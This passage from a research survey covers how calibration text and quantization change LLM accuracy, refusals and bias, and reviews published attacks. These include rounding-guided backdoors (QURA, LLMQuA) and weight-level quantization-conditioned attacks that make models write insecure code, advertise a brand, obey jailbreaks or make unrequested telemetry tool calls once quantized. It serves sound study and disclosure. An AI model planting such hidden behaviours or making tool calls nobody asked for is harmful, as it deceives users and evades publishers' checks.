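Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. WikiText and reasoning text produced similar average activation sizes in each channel, with the same outlier channels. But a two-dimensional plot of whole sets of activations separated the two kinds of text, while mathematics and programming samples grouped together. Changing the text therefore altered the combinations of inputs that guide GPTQ but had little effect on the channel averages that guide AWQ.

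The length of calibration samples can affect accuracy even when their subject barely does. FlatQuant, which gained only 0.2 points from reasoning text, scored 32.5% with calibration samples of 2,000 tokens, 38.4% with 4,000 and 43.0% with 8,000. The cause is a quirk of this model. Its cache contains extreme values that move between channels as the text gets longer, so short samples don't capture where those values appear in longer text. A record that names the dataset but not the sample length would omit a setting that changed the score by more than ten points.

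The GPTQ result comes from one model with 1.5 billion weights, quantized to 3 bits. Larger models lose less at that width, so a better calibration text would recover less. Even so, Liu and colleagues used self-written reasoning text for all their other GPTQ experiments.

### Confidence and unanswerable questions

Quantization can leave a model's answers unchanged but make it much more or less confident in them. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 51% probability to one option and 49% to the other before quantization, and 95% to the first option afterwards. Software that refers uncertain cases to a person would no longer refer this one.

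One study quantized eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights to 4 bits, mostly with GPTQ, and measured how often each version agreed with its full-precision original. In one test, the models had to decide whether questions from SQuAD 2.0 could be answered from the short passages that came with them. The quantized models calibrated on WikiText made the same decision as the originals 74.5% of the time.

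To improve on this, Yang and colleagues looked for questions on which the full-precision model was close to evenly split. They scored each question as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options, so a 51–49 split scores 0.98 and a 95–5 split scores 0.10. They took 96 of the 128 calibration samples from the highest-scoring questions and filled the rest with ordinary text and random questions. Agreement rose to 85.0%. The average difference between the quantized and original models in the share of questions they treated as answerable fell from 23 percentage points to 10.

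Most of that improvement didn't require careful selection. Randomly chosen questions and answers reached 82.7%, so replacing encyclopedia prose with text in the task's format closed about three quarters of the gap. Doubtful questions alone reached 80.8%, less than when they were mixed with ordinary text. Some of the candidates also came from SQuAD 2.0's own training questions, which are very similar to the test questions but don't overlap with them.

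The selected text did worse than randomly chosen task questions on six sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, with 81.8% agreement against 83.6%. NF4, which uses no calibration text, agreed most often with the original models, at 86.4%. NF4 could therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who wants a quantized model to stand in for the original across many uses and can't find out how a GPTQ file was calibrated.

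Yang and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why the choice of calibration text affects some tests and not others. A model's preference between its top two options flips only if quantization raises the runner-up's score, relative to the leader's, by more than the original gap. A confident answer can therefore survive errors large enough to flip a close one. Deciding whether to answer at all is often a close decision, so it is a more sensitive test than picking the obvious ending to a story.

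### When the text matters

The type of test accounts for much of the disagreement between the early studies and the later ones. A multiple-choice question requires one decision, usually with a comfortable margin, while a worked solution requires a long series of them. If a quantized model chose the same next token as the original 99.9% of the time, it would reproduce a 1,000-token answer exactly only 37% of the time. Most of the differences would be harmless changes of wording, but any of them could introduce an arithmetic error. Small changes in the weights, such as those from swapping one calibration text for another, can therefore affect results in mathematics and code while multiple-choice scores stay the same.

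Accuracy, like perplexity, suffers more at lower bit widths. Calibrated on its own reasoning, the 1.5-billion-weight model in Liu's study scored 2.1 points below full precision with GPTQ at 4 bits and 10.7 points below at 3 bits. At one bit, calibration text becomes essential. In Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), *All for 1-Bit*, plain rounding to one bit gives Llama 3 8B a perplexity of about 2.6 million, against 6.14 at full precision. The paper's method uses calibration text to decide which inputs and outputs of each layer matter most, and again to tune the scales until the quantized model's predictions resemble the original's. Calibration text influences a one-bit file more than a 4-bit one, so which text was used probably matters more too.

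The evidence for the usual advice to prefer AWQ is mixed. Lin and colleagues, Chimoto and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all found AWQ much steadier than GPTQ when the calibration text changed, as the mathematics of the two methods predicts. He and colleagues, however, found that subject-matched text changed the results of both methods by similar amounts. Their scores were unstable, so the other three findings are more likely to be right, but AWQ's steadiness on perplexity may not carry over fully to code and mathematics.

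The effect of a mismatch between the calibration text and the intended use depends on how differently the two texts activate the model, whether the quantization method uses that difference, and whether the task is sensitive enough to show it. Random punctuation looks nothing like real use, yet calibrating on it did no visible harm to newer models at 4 bits on English multiple-choice questions. WikiText is much closer to a worked mathematics solution, but calibrating on it lowered a GPTQ model's score by almost ten points at 3 bits.

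For a 4-bit AWQ model used for everyday English, an unknown calibration text is therefore a minor concern. The risk is greater for GPTQ files, at 3 bits or fewer, and for people who work in Hausa or rely on the model for long calculations. None of these experiments used llama.cpp's importance matrix. It has a single value per input, so it should behave more like AWQ than GPTQ, but at 2 or 3 bits this is a guess.

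## Effects on refusals and other safety behavior

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon. The tests in the previous section hardly measure this behavior, so a quantized model could pass all of them and still answer requests that the original refuses. Researchers look for such changes by giving models sets of harmful requests and reporting either the refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines, or the attack success rate, the share it carries out.

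Most of these studies compare quantization methods, and very few vary the calibration text. The main one that varies it tested methods that train the model on the text, which is very different from using the text to measure activations.

### Why perplexity could miss a lost refusal

The usual calibration texts, such as web pages and Wikipedia articles, contain few requests that a chat model would refuse, and they lack the chat format in which refusals normally occur. GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp are all designed to keep the output error small on the calibration text, and an error in a weight that matters only for refusals would add very little to that output error.

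Suppose input A to a layer is 5 while the model processes a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and input B is always 0.5. If one calibration token in 10,000 belongs to a harmful request, the average squares are 0.0025 for A and 0.25 for B. An importance matrix would then give A a hundredth of B's importance, although A is ten times as large as B on a harmful request. If one token in ten belonged to such a request, A's average square would be 2.5, and A would be ten times as important as B.

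Perplexity would probably not reveal the damage, because testers usually compute it on Wikipedia text too. Even perplexity computed on conversations could miss it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites earlier research showing that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A change in those tokens would almost disappear in an average over hundreds of tokens.

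Rounding errors that partly undo a model's chat training could weaken its refusals and improve its perplexity at the same time. In *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured a WikiText-2 perplexity of 6.14 for Llama 3.1 8B before its chat training and 7.23 afterwards, where lower is better.

Wee and colleagues hypothesize that quantization weakens safety training because the usual methods minimize only the output error. A direct test would keep the model and the quantization method fixed, change only the calibration text, and count refusals.

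### Comparisons of quantization methods

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, quantized the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with four methods. AWQ and QUIK both round weights to evenly spaced levels, but QUIK leaves a few sensitive columns unquantized. QUIP# and AQLM replace groups of weights with entries from a table. The researchers asked each model 1,067 questions, chosen because GPT-4o rated itself likely to decline them. Another model, Gemma 2 27B, judged whether each answer was safe. These are the percentages of safe answers:

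| Method | Bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP# | 4 | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QUIP# | 2 | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0 | 77.9 |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AQLM at 2 bits was safer on Llama than QUIP# at 4 bits, so using fewer bits did not always reduce safety.

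Five linguists checked the judge by labeling answers from four versions of Llama, two of them quantized, and the judge agreed with them 92% of the time. The linguists rated 90.6% of the full-precision model's answers as safe, and 90.8% of the 4-bit QUIK version's. They rated 78.8% of the 2-bit QUIP# version's answers as safe, about five points below the judge's figure, and classed another 6.3% as gibberish or repetition. Only the judge scored the other quantized versions. The audit has since grown to 66 quantized variants and, according to Kaya, still shows no method to be consistently safest.

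Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses. The study tested 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while the quality score improved or dropped by less than 2 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ.

The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ. Banterhearts' *Alignment Robustness Under Quantization* (2026), a longer report from the same project, found that quantization cut the model's refusal rate from 93.6% to 25.5%. The model's score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8.5 points, so a publisher who checked only quality would have approved it. Banterhearts suggests that quality rose because the model wrote long answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals, but this is unlikely because the quality tests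 used ordinary tasks such as summaries and code.

These refusal rates come from a program that looks for about 15 typical refusal phrases, and quantized models often refuse in other words. When a judge model read the answers, the refusal rate of the same GPTQ model was 55.7%. For Phi-2 with GPTQ, the program found 3.2% refusals and the judge found 41.9%. The losses are still large, but the headline figures exaggerate them. With the judge's labels, the largest change in refusal rate for each format, in percentage points, was:

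| Format | Models tested | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 |

The marked difference between Q4_K_M and the two calibrated methods would fit the idea that calibrating on ordinary text shifts rounding errors onto refusal behavior. But Q4_K_M also uses more bits per weight and smaller groups, either of which could explain why its refusal behavior changed less.

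Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ. They collected about 322,000 responses from nine chat models and used six other models to judge them. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed level or fell for seven of the nine. The clearest increase was in SmolLM3 3B, already the weakest model at full precision, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They concluded that raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, was a bigger risk than quantizing.

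These studies all vary the method, the bit width or the model, but none varies only the calibration text, so their tables can't show how much of any change came from that text.

### The pattern of the rounding errors

Kaya asked whether a change in refusals depends on the size of the rounding errors or on their exact pattern. The main experiment used plain rounding to 4 bits, without calibration text, on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Quantization shifted refusals in opposite directions in two of them.

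Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so the drop in compliance did not reflect better judgment.

Qwen2.5 3B became easier to misuse, but only when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. A judge model classified 24.2% of the continuations as harmful, up from 18.0%. Kaya's hand labels showed a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

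For the two models that changed, Kaya then built versions with artificial errors of the same size as the real ones. For each model, six versions used shuffled rounding errors or random noise, and their average effect was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). Reversing the sign of every real error shifted both models in the opposite direction, though neither result was significant by itself. Scaling the errors up or down changed behavior almost in proportion. So the changes depended on the particular errors that rounding produced.

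With half-size errors, Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points, while its prediction loss on ordinary replies rose by only 0.005 per token, or about 0.5% in perplexity. This is good evidence that refusals can change while perplexity barely changes. Llama refused more often, though, so the hypothesis that rounding erodes refusals is incomplete.

The calibration text is one of the things that determine the pattern of rounding errors in GPTQ and AWQ, so changing it could change refusals. But Kaya's results give no sign that ordinary calibration text does special harm. On Llama, the change in compliance was −10.3 points with plain rounding, −5.2 with GPTQ and +1.0 with AWQ. On Qwen, it was +6.2 with plain rounding and +4.8 with AWQ. In all three comparisons, the method that used calibration text stayed closer to the original model. (The GPTQ version of Qwen was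 broken, so Kaya excluded it.)

Kadadekar also tested Llama 3.2 3B and found that its refusal rate fell by 22.7 points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. The two studies used different quantization software, prompts and ways of recognizing a refusal. They may well have used different calibration texts too, but nobody can tell from the results whether that mattered.

Banterhearts suggests that refusals may depend on a small set of weights that nothing in AWQ or GPTQ specifically protects. Kadadekar looked for such weights directly by picking the 5% of neurons in each layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. In the AWQ and GPTQ models, these neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. The ratio was no higher in the models that lost their refusals than in those that kept them, so the extra error can't explain the losses by itself.

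### Harmful text as training data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, did vary the text. They quantized the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the help of three small datasets of ten examples each. One held ordinary conversations from a collection called UltraChat. Another held harmful requests with harmful answers, and the third paired innocent-looking instructions with answers meant to make the model more compliant, often through role-play. At full precision, the attack success rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. At 4 bits, it was, in percent:

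| Model and method | Ordinary conversations | Compliance through role-play | Harmful requests and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 7B, AQLM | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B, LLM-QAT | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 7B, QLoRA | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

(The paper's running text gives different values for a few of these, such as 83.7 where the table has 71.2, but the pattern is the same.)

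Ten harmful examples were enough to undo most of Llama's safety training. This does not show that ten harmful passages in a GPTQ calibration set would do the same, because all three methods in the table train the model on the examples. LLM-QAT adjusts all the weights while simulating the effect of rounding. AQLM, as used here, includes a round of fine-tuning. QLoRA rounds the weights to NF4 without any text and then trains small extra matrices on the examples, so the examples do not affect its rounding.

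Training raises the probability of the words in the examples, so a model trained on harmful answers learns to give them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research showed even slight fine-tuning can weaken the safety of a full-precision model. The results at different bit widths also suggest that training was the main cause. An 8-bit step is 16 times finer than a 4-bit one, yet after training on the harmful answers, AQLM's attack success rate on Llama was 75.3% at 8 bits and 77.4% at 4 bits. If rounding errors had caused most of the harm, the 8-bit model should have been much safer.

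GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp's importance matrix, by contrast, only measure activations. Adding harmful requests to the calibration text steers these methods toward reproducing the original model's outputs on such requests more accurately, and the original model usually refuses them. A few harmful requests could therefore plausibly protect refusals. The effect of adding harmful answers is less clear, because the methods then preserve the activations of a model that is already complying.

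The paper lists AWQ as a method that needs no dataset, although AWQ uses calibration text. The same AWQ result, 42.4% for Llama at 4 bits, therefore appears under all three datasets. This doesn't show that AWQ resists harmful calibration text, because the researchers never calibrated it on any.

The 42.4% is also hard to compare with the 0.3% at full precision, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested AWQ with sampling settings designed to weaken refusals. With the same settings, the full-precision model reached 25.1%. Across the six settings, 4-bit AWQ added 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points for Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 for Gemma.

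### Changing the objective

If the hypothesis is right, a publisher could remedy the problem by calibrating on text that triggers refusals, or by keeping ordinary text and changing what the quantization method tries to preserve. Researchers have worked mostly on the second approach.

Wee and colleagues call their method Alignment-Aware Quantization, or AAQ. It needs the chat model and the base model it came from, both at full precision, and it uses 128 ordinary samples from WikiText-2. Before rounding, the software applies adjustable scalings and rotations to each layer's weights, with matching changes to the inputs. It tunes these adjustments to minimize

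loss = distance from the chat model − 0.75 × distance from the base model

The software measures each distance using next-token probabilities. For the distance to the chat model, it uses the 500 tokens with the highest probability under that model. For the distance to the base model, it uses the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two full-precision models, where chat training had the largest effect. The tuning keeps the quantized model close to the chat model and pushes it away from the base model. GPTQ then does the final rounding.

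The researchers tested 4-bit models in which both weights and activations had 4 bits, a much harsher setting than rounding weights alone. They scored safety with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Perplexity | SafetyBench, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, full precision | 6.14 | 50.3 |
| Chat model, full precision | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.6 |
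| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| AAQ | 8.41 | 60.1 |

AAQ recovered about half of the safety score that OSTQuant, the strongest alternative, had lost, but its perplexity was slightly worse. AAQ led OSTQuant by only 0.8 points on Llama 2 7B and 0.7 points on Mistral 7B.

SafetyBench may not measure refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to an "abliterated" copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a version altered to remove the activation pattern behind refusals. The copy scored 73.9%, the same as the original. On open-ended questions, 63.3% of the copy's answers were safe, compared with 93.1% of the original's. A model can evidently recognize the safe option in a multiple-choice question and still answer harmful requests, so AAQ's results don't show that it preserves refusals.

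Q-resafe, a method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, repairs the model after quantization. It gives the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, and trains the quantized one to prefer the original's answers. It updates only the weights that matter most for those answers, by default the top 60%. With prompts from ordinary conversations, it reduced the attack success rate to 1.8% for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B and to 12.4% for a 2-bit version. Like AAQ, it needs no harmful text, because the comparison with the original model supplies the information about safety. The repair prompts also affect the published weights, so a complete record would have to list them.

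For AWQ, the same researchers skipped the training and kept the safety-critical weights in 16 bits. At one of the altered sampling settings, the attack success rate was 29.8% for the original Llama, 37.1% with AWQ alone and 30.6% with AWQ plus the protected weights. This is consistent with errors in particular weights damaging refusals. But if they protected the default 60% of weights, the model would average over 11 bits per weight, and protecting a random 60% might have helped nearly as much.

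*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also protects critical weights, and its tests include harmful prompts in English, Korean and Arabic. *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantization with restoring safety that fine-tuning has weakened.

### Safety prompts and chat text in the calibration set

Adding harmful requests to the calibration text would be much simpler than any of these methods, but published tests of this on weights are hard to find. The closest example, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), concerns the cache of intermediate results. It describes a procedure that uses 20 prompts, 19 of them harmful requests, as calibration data to measure how vulnerable a critical layer is. The weights do not change, so the results can't show how the same prompts would affect GPTQ or AWQ.

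Some community publishers, such as bartowski and Unsloth, already calibrate with chat text. Their stated aim is usefulness, and it is unknown whether calibrating this way also protects refusals. Yang and colleagues found that calibrating on questions and answers instead of WikiText kept quantized models closer to the originals when deciding whether a question was answerable. This is somewhat encouraging, because that decision resembles deciding whether to refuse.

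The largest gap in the evidence is for files made with an importance matrix. Kaya tested llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format only without a matrix, and found no significant change in either of the two models. Kadadekar's comparison doesn't separate GGUF files by whether they were made with a matrix. A matrix changes the scales, and therefore the pattern of rounding errors, so Q4_K_M's good results may not hold for files made with one.

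### Measured and inferred effects

Studies have found that quantization can make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the model and the method, and that perplexity doesn't always reveal the change. They have also found that training a model on a few harmful examples during or after quantization destroys much of its safety training. The choice of calibration text plausibly changes refusals in GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF files too, given how these methods work and how much the text affects performance on mathematics and code, but none of these studies tests this directly.

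An experiment to settle the question would need several samples of each kind of text. In Kaya's study, the six random sets of errors, each the same size as the real ones, changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Two GPTQ files calibrated on different texts could therefore differ by several points by chance. Single answers are even less reliable. The judge changed its label on 3% to 10% of prompts for an 8-bit version whose overall rates did not change significantly.

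The test would also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a file that refuses more of everything would look safer. Until someone runs this test, a user who depends on a model's refusals can compare the quantized file with the original on the same prompts, as Kaya recommends. Another option is to use an 8-bit file, since the study found no significant change at 8 bits.

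## Whether a chosen calibration set can bias outputs

The effects described so far were accidental. A publisher picked some text, and the quantized model came out better or worse at Hausa, arithmetic or refusing harmful requests. Someone could also deliberately aim for a particular result, such as a model that favors one company or answers requests it should refuse. How much they could bias the model depends on what they control.

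Someone who controls only the calibration text runs an official release of a tool on a genuine model and chooses only the sentences. Someone who controls the quantizing program can change how it rounds. This might be a publisher running altered code, or an outsider who slips altered code into a package that publishers install. Someone who controls the full-precision weights doesn't need to control the text or the program. They upload a model that behaves well at full precision and wait for other people to quantize it with unaltered tools and honestly chosen text.

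Someone could make a quantized model behave worse than the original by altering the quantization program, altering the weights, or choosing the calibration text. An accurate record of the calibration text would expose only the last of these. Researchers have repeatedly produced targeted misbehavior by altering the program or the weights, but there is much less evidence that the choice of text alone can produce it.

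### What limits text alone

GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp's importance matrix all try to keep each layer's outputs close to the original's on the calibration text. Each token adds a squared error, which can't be negative, to the total. The choice of text therefore changes how much different errors count, but no text can lower the total for departing from the original layer's outputs. If the calibration text praised one car maker a thousand times, GPTQ would more accurately reproduce what the original model computes on such praise, but the model would not learn to praise the car maker.

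Omission is the more promising route. Calibrating on Japanese web pages instead of English ones, for example, nearly halved the mathematics score of He and colleagues' GPTQ version of Llama 3 8B. A publisher could probably weaken a chosen ability in this way, and perhaps refusals too, though nobody in the studies above tried it. Producing a specific new behavior is harder, because the rounding errors would have to add up to it. (The Q-resafe results are no counterexample, since those methods trained the model on the harmful examples.)

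The size of a rounding step also limits the damage a chosen calibration set can do. With AWQ and llama.cpp, the rounding error in a weight is at most half a step whatever the calibration text, unless the software clips the weight. GPTQ can move weights somewhat further because it adjusts them before rounding. At 8 bits, the same calibration choices move weights only about a sixteenth as far as at 4 bits.

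The step-size limit does not hold for inputs that the calibration text never activates, because LLM Compressor sets their weights to zero, making the error as large as the weight itself. This matters mostly for older models such as OPT, whose activation function turns every negative number into zero. Most newer models use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero.

A person who controls only the text also has far fewer choices than one who controls the program. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and an altered program can decide separately how to round each of them. The text influences rounding through far fewer numbers, even in GPTQ, and all 4,096 rows share them, so it can't make an error count more in one row than in another. The same text passes through every layer, so nobody can choose one layer's activations without changing those of the others.

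Yang and colleagues showed that small errors can still matter when a model gives two outputs nearly equal probability. Calibration text alone is therefore more likely to change which of two pronouns a model ranks higher, or whether it refuses a borderline request, than to make it recommend a particular product.

### Three texts in an unmodified program

While testing their own method, Fair-GPTQ, Proskurina and colleagues compared three calibration texts for ordinary 4-bit GPTQ on the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. One was C4 web pages. The other two, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, are collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it.

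The researchers measured bias in three ways. UnQover contains questions about people that cannot be answered from the information given, and its score is the percentage for which the model correctly chooses "unknown". The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely. The occupation–gender score is the same measure for short statements about 388 occupations. On the last two, 50 means that the model favors neither side. The researchers measured general ability with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to everyday descriptions.

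| Version | Perplexity | HellaSwag | UnQover | CrowS-Pairs | Occupation–gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.14 | 57.02 | 73.14 | 60.70 | 43.02 |
| GPTQ, C4 | 7.48 | 57.07 | 71.26 | 60.55 | 64.39 |
| GPTQ, StereoSet | 7.59 | 56.55 | 71.71 | 60.15 | 61.54 |
| GPTQ, CrowS-Pairs | 7.69 | 56.86 | 71.99 | 60.94 | 58.12 |

The occupation–gender score rose by at least 15 points and crossed the neutral value of 50, while the HellaSwag score stayed within about half a point of the original. A publisher who checked only general ability would have missed this shift. Most of the shift came from quantization itself. The choice of calibration text accounts for the remaining spread of 6.3 points, or about 24 of the 388 occupations.

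Even that spread may be mostly chance. In another experiment on the chat version of Mistral 7B, the same researchers made five calibration sets that differed only in which tenth of StereoSet they left out. The occupation–gender scores of the resulting Fair-GPTQ models had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Three random draws with that standard deviation typically span about 5.4 points, almost as much as the three different texts did. The comparison is rough because the model and the method differ, but it gives little reason to think the subject of the text caused the spread.

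The other scores don't suggest steering either. Calibrating on the CrowS-Pairs test sentences themselves gave a CrowS-Pairs score within a quarter of a point of the original model's. For Mistral with ordinary GPTQ, UnQover accuracy was 33.3% after calibration on StereoSet, 32.0% after calibration on CrowS-Pairs, and 29.1% on average after calibration on a mixture of the two. If the content of the text were pushing the model in a predictable direction, the mixture's accuracy should have been between the other two.

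A publisher could exploit chance without being able to steer a model's outputs. They could quantize the model many times, each with a different ordinary calibration sample, measure the behavior they want in each file, and upload the file that shows it most. The best of 50 random draws usually lies a little over two standard deviations above the average, or about 7 points at a standard deviation of 3.2. Kaya's random sets of rounding errors changed Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts by similar amounts. Part of the gain would disappear on new prompts, because the publisher would also be selecting for favorable measurement error. The rest would persist, and the calibration text would look ordinary.

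### Changing the program

In Fair-GPTQ's main experiment, Proskurina and colleagues gave the same sentence pairs to ordinary GPTQ and to their modified version, which separates the program's influence from the text's. The modified version adds a penalty that grows when the quantized layer responds differently to the two sentences of a pair, such as "She is good at math" and "He is good at math".

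On Mistral 7B, UnQover accuracy was 35.58% at full precision, 33.30% with ordinary GPTQ and 58.89% with Fair-GPTQ. Fair-GPTQ also lowered HellaSwag accuracy by 1.7 points and raised perplexity from 5.88 to 6.29. Strengthening the penalty raised UnQover accuracy only up to a point. A stronger penalty raised it to 75.46%, but doubling that penalty lowered it to 39.54% and cut HellaSwag accuracy to 54.8%.

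The gain varied a lot between models and texts. Averaged over the five resampled calibration sets, Mistral went from 29.10% to 48.98%, a smaller gain than in the headline result. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 14.03% to 26.66%, but this only recovered most of the drop that ordinary GPTQ had caused from the full-precision score of 30.06%.

For Qwen2.5, the choice of calibration text mattered much more when the quantization program compared the sentences with each other, as Fair-GPTQ does. With ordinary GPTQ, UnQover accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between calibration on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs. With Fair-GPTQ, the difference was 5.7 points (73.55% and 79.24%).

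Fair-GPTQ's effect depended on the pairing. Pairs of unrelated sentences barely changed the CrowS-Pairs score of a small OPT model, from 65.5 to 64.6, while genuine pairs lowered it to 62.9 or 59.6 (the paper's tables disagree).

Fair-GPTQ presents a method for reducing stereotypes but does not test whether the same approach could increase them. It also can't show how much rounding alone can change a model's behavior, because its program changes the weights before rounding any of them.

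*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind Q-resafe) describes QURA, an attack that leaves the full-precision weights alone and only changes whether each weight is rounded up or down. The attack assumes that someone has tampered with the quantizing program. The user supplies a genuine model and a small, clean calibration set, then checks that the result is still accurate. The quantized model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, such as a small patch in an image or a short phrase before a text, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

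The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most cases. At 4 bits, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on most image models and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.87 points compared with standard quantization. On VGG-16, an image classifier, it succeeded 100% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.86 points. Each weight was rounded to one of its two neighboring levels, so no stored weight was more than one step from the original. Rounding can evidently introduce a complete hidden behavior if someone controls whether each weight is rounded up or down.

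The attack was generally weaker at 8 bits, as the step-size argument predicts, though VGG-16 still reached 83.61% on one dataset and a small vision transformer stayed close to 100%. At 8 bits, the program also had to override more of the rounding choices that protect accuracy. Where the trigger and ordinary accuracy required opposite rounding directions in the image models, it favored the trigger for 3% of the weights at 4 bits and 20% at 8 bits.

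QURA's tests covered image classifiers and BERT, a 2018 text model that is tiny by current standards. In *LLMQuA*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that QURA does not carry over directly to large language models. One reason they give is that calibration sets for these models are small and not specific to any task, which gives an attacker little to work with.

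The new LLMQuA attack, also placed in the quantization stage, reduced a model's accuracy at content moderation by up to 67.91% on examples it had previously classified correctly. In a second scenario, the quantized model refused more than 90% of the harmless questions the attacker targeted. General ability hardly changed on average. However, LLMQuA alters the quantized weights directly instead of only choosing rounding directions, so it is better evidence of what a tampered program can do to a language model than of what rounding itself can do.

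Neither attack requires anything suspicious in the user's calibration text. A publisher who unknowingly ran the tampered code could list every sentence of that text accurately without revealing the attack.

### Changing the weights

In a quantization-conditioned attack, the full-precision model behaves well and the harmful behavior appears only after somebody quantizes it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues first demonstrated one on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Such attacks work because many slightly different weights round to the same stored value. A model's creator can therefore prepare two models that differ at full precision but become nearly the same file once quantized, and publish the one that looks harmless.

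The 2024 attack worked on formats with simple fixed rules, such as NF4. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues extended it to llama.cpp's K-quants. They assume the attacker publishes only the full-precision model, knows which formats are popular, and can't change the quantizing program. An unsuspecting community publisher then makes and shares the GGUF files.

The team prepared a separate altered version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of three behaviors. This is how each one behaved before and after quantization to Q4_K_M, in percent:

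| Behavior | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions without security flaws | 71.5 | 99.9 | 20.0 |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86.9 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24.2 |

At full precision the altered model wrote safer code than the original, which would make it attractive to download. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 65.7% to 64.6% after quantization, so a routine check of the quantized file would have looked fine. The researchers also altered a Llama 3.2 3B model so that it complied with none of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 75% of them at Q4_K_M. Its MMLU score changed by at most 0.1 points.

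Using more bits gave little protection. At Q6_K, only 19.0% of the code completions were free of flaws, and 80.5% of answers mentioned McDonald's. QURA's results at 8 bits were weaker, probably because QURA has to create the behavior out of rounding errors. An attacker who controls the weights can train the behavior in beforehand, and needs the rounding only to hide it.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, applied the idea to agents, models that act by calling software tools. The danger is greater with agents because a program may carry out a harmful tool call before anyone reads it. They altered six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights and tested three behaviors, such as calling a tool the user had not asked for. The attack never succeeded at full precision, but it succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases in the most vulnerable of three simple formats (NF4, FP4 and 8-bit integers).

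Their demonstration with a 9-billion-weight model produced a worse result than they had designed. Two servers loaded the same weights from disk, and one ran them at 16 bits and the other in NF4. When asked for a simple investment calculation without the trigger phrase, the NF4 server made unrequested calls to a telemetry tool in all ten runs, while the 16-bit server made none. The earlier tests had missed this because their harmless examples never gave the model access to that tool.

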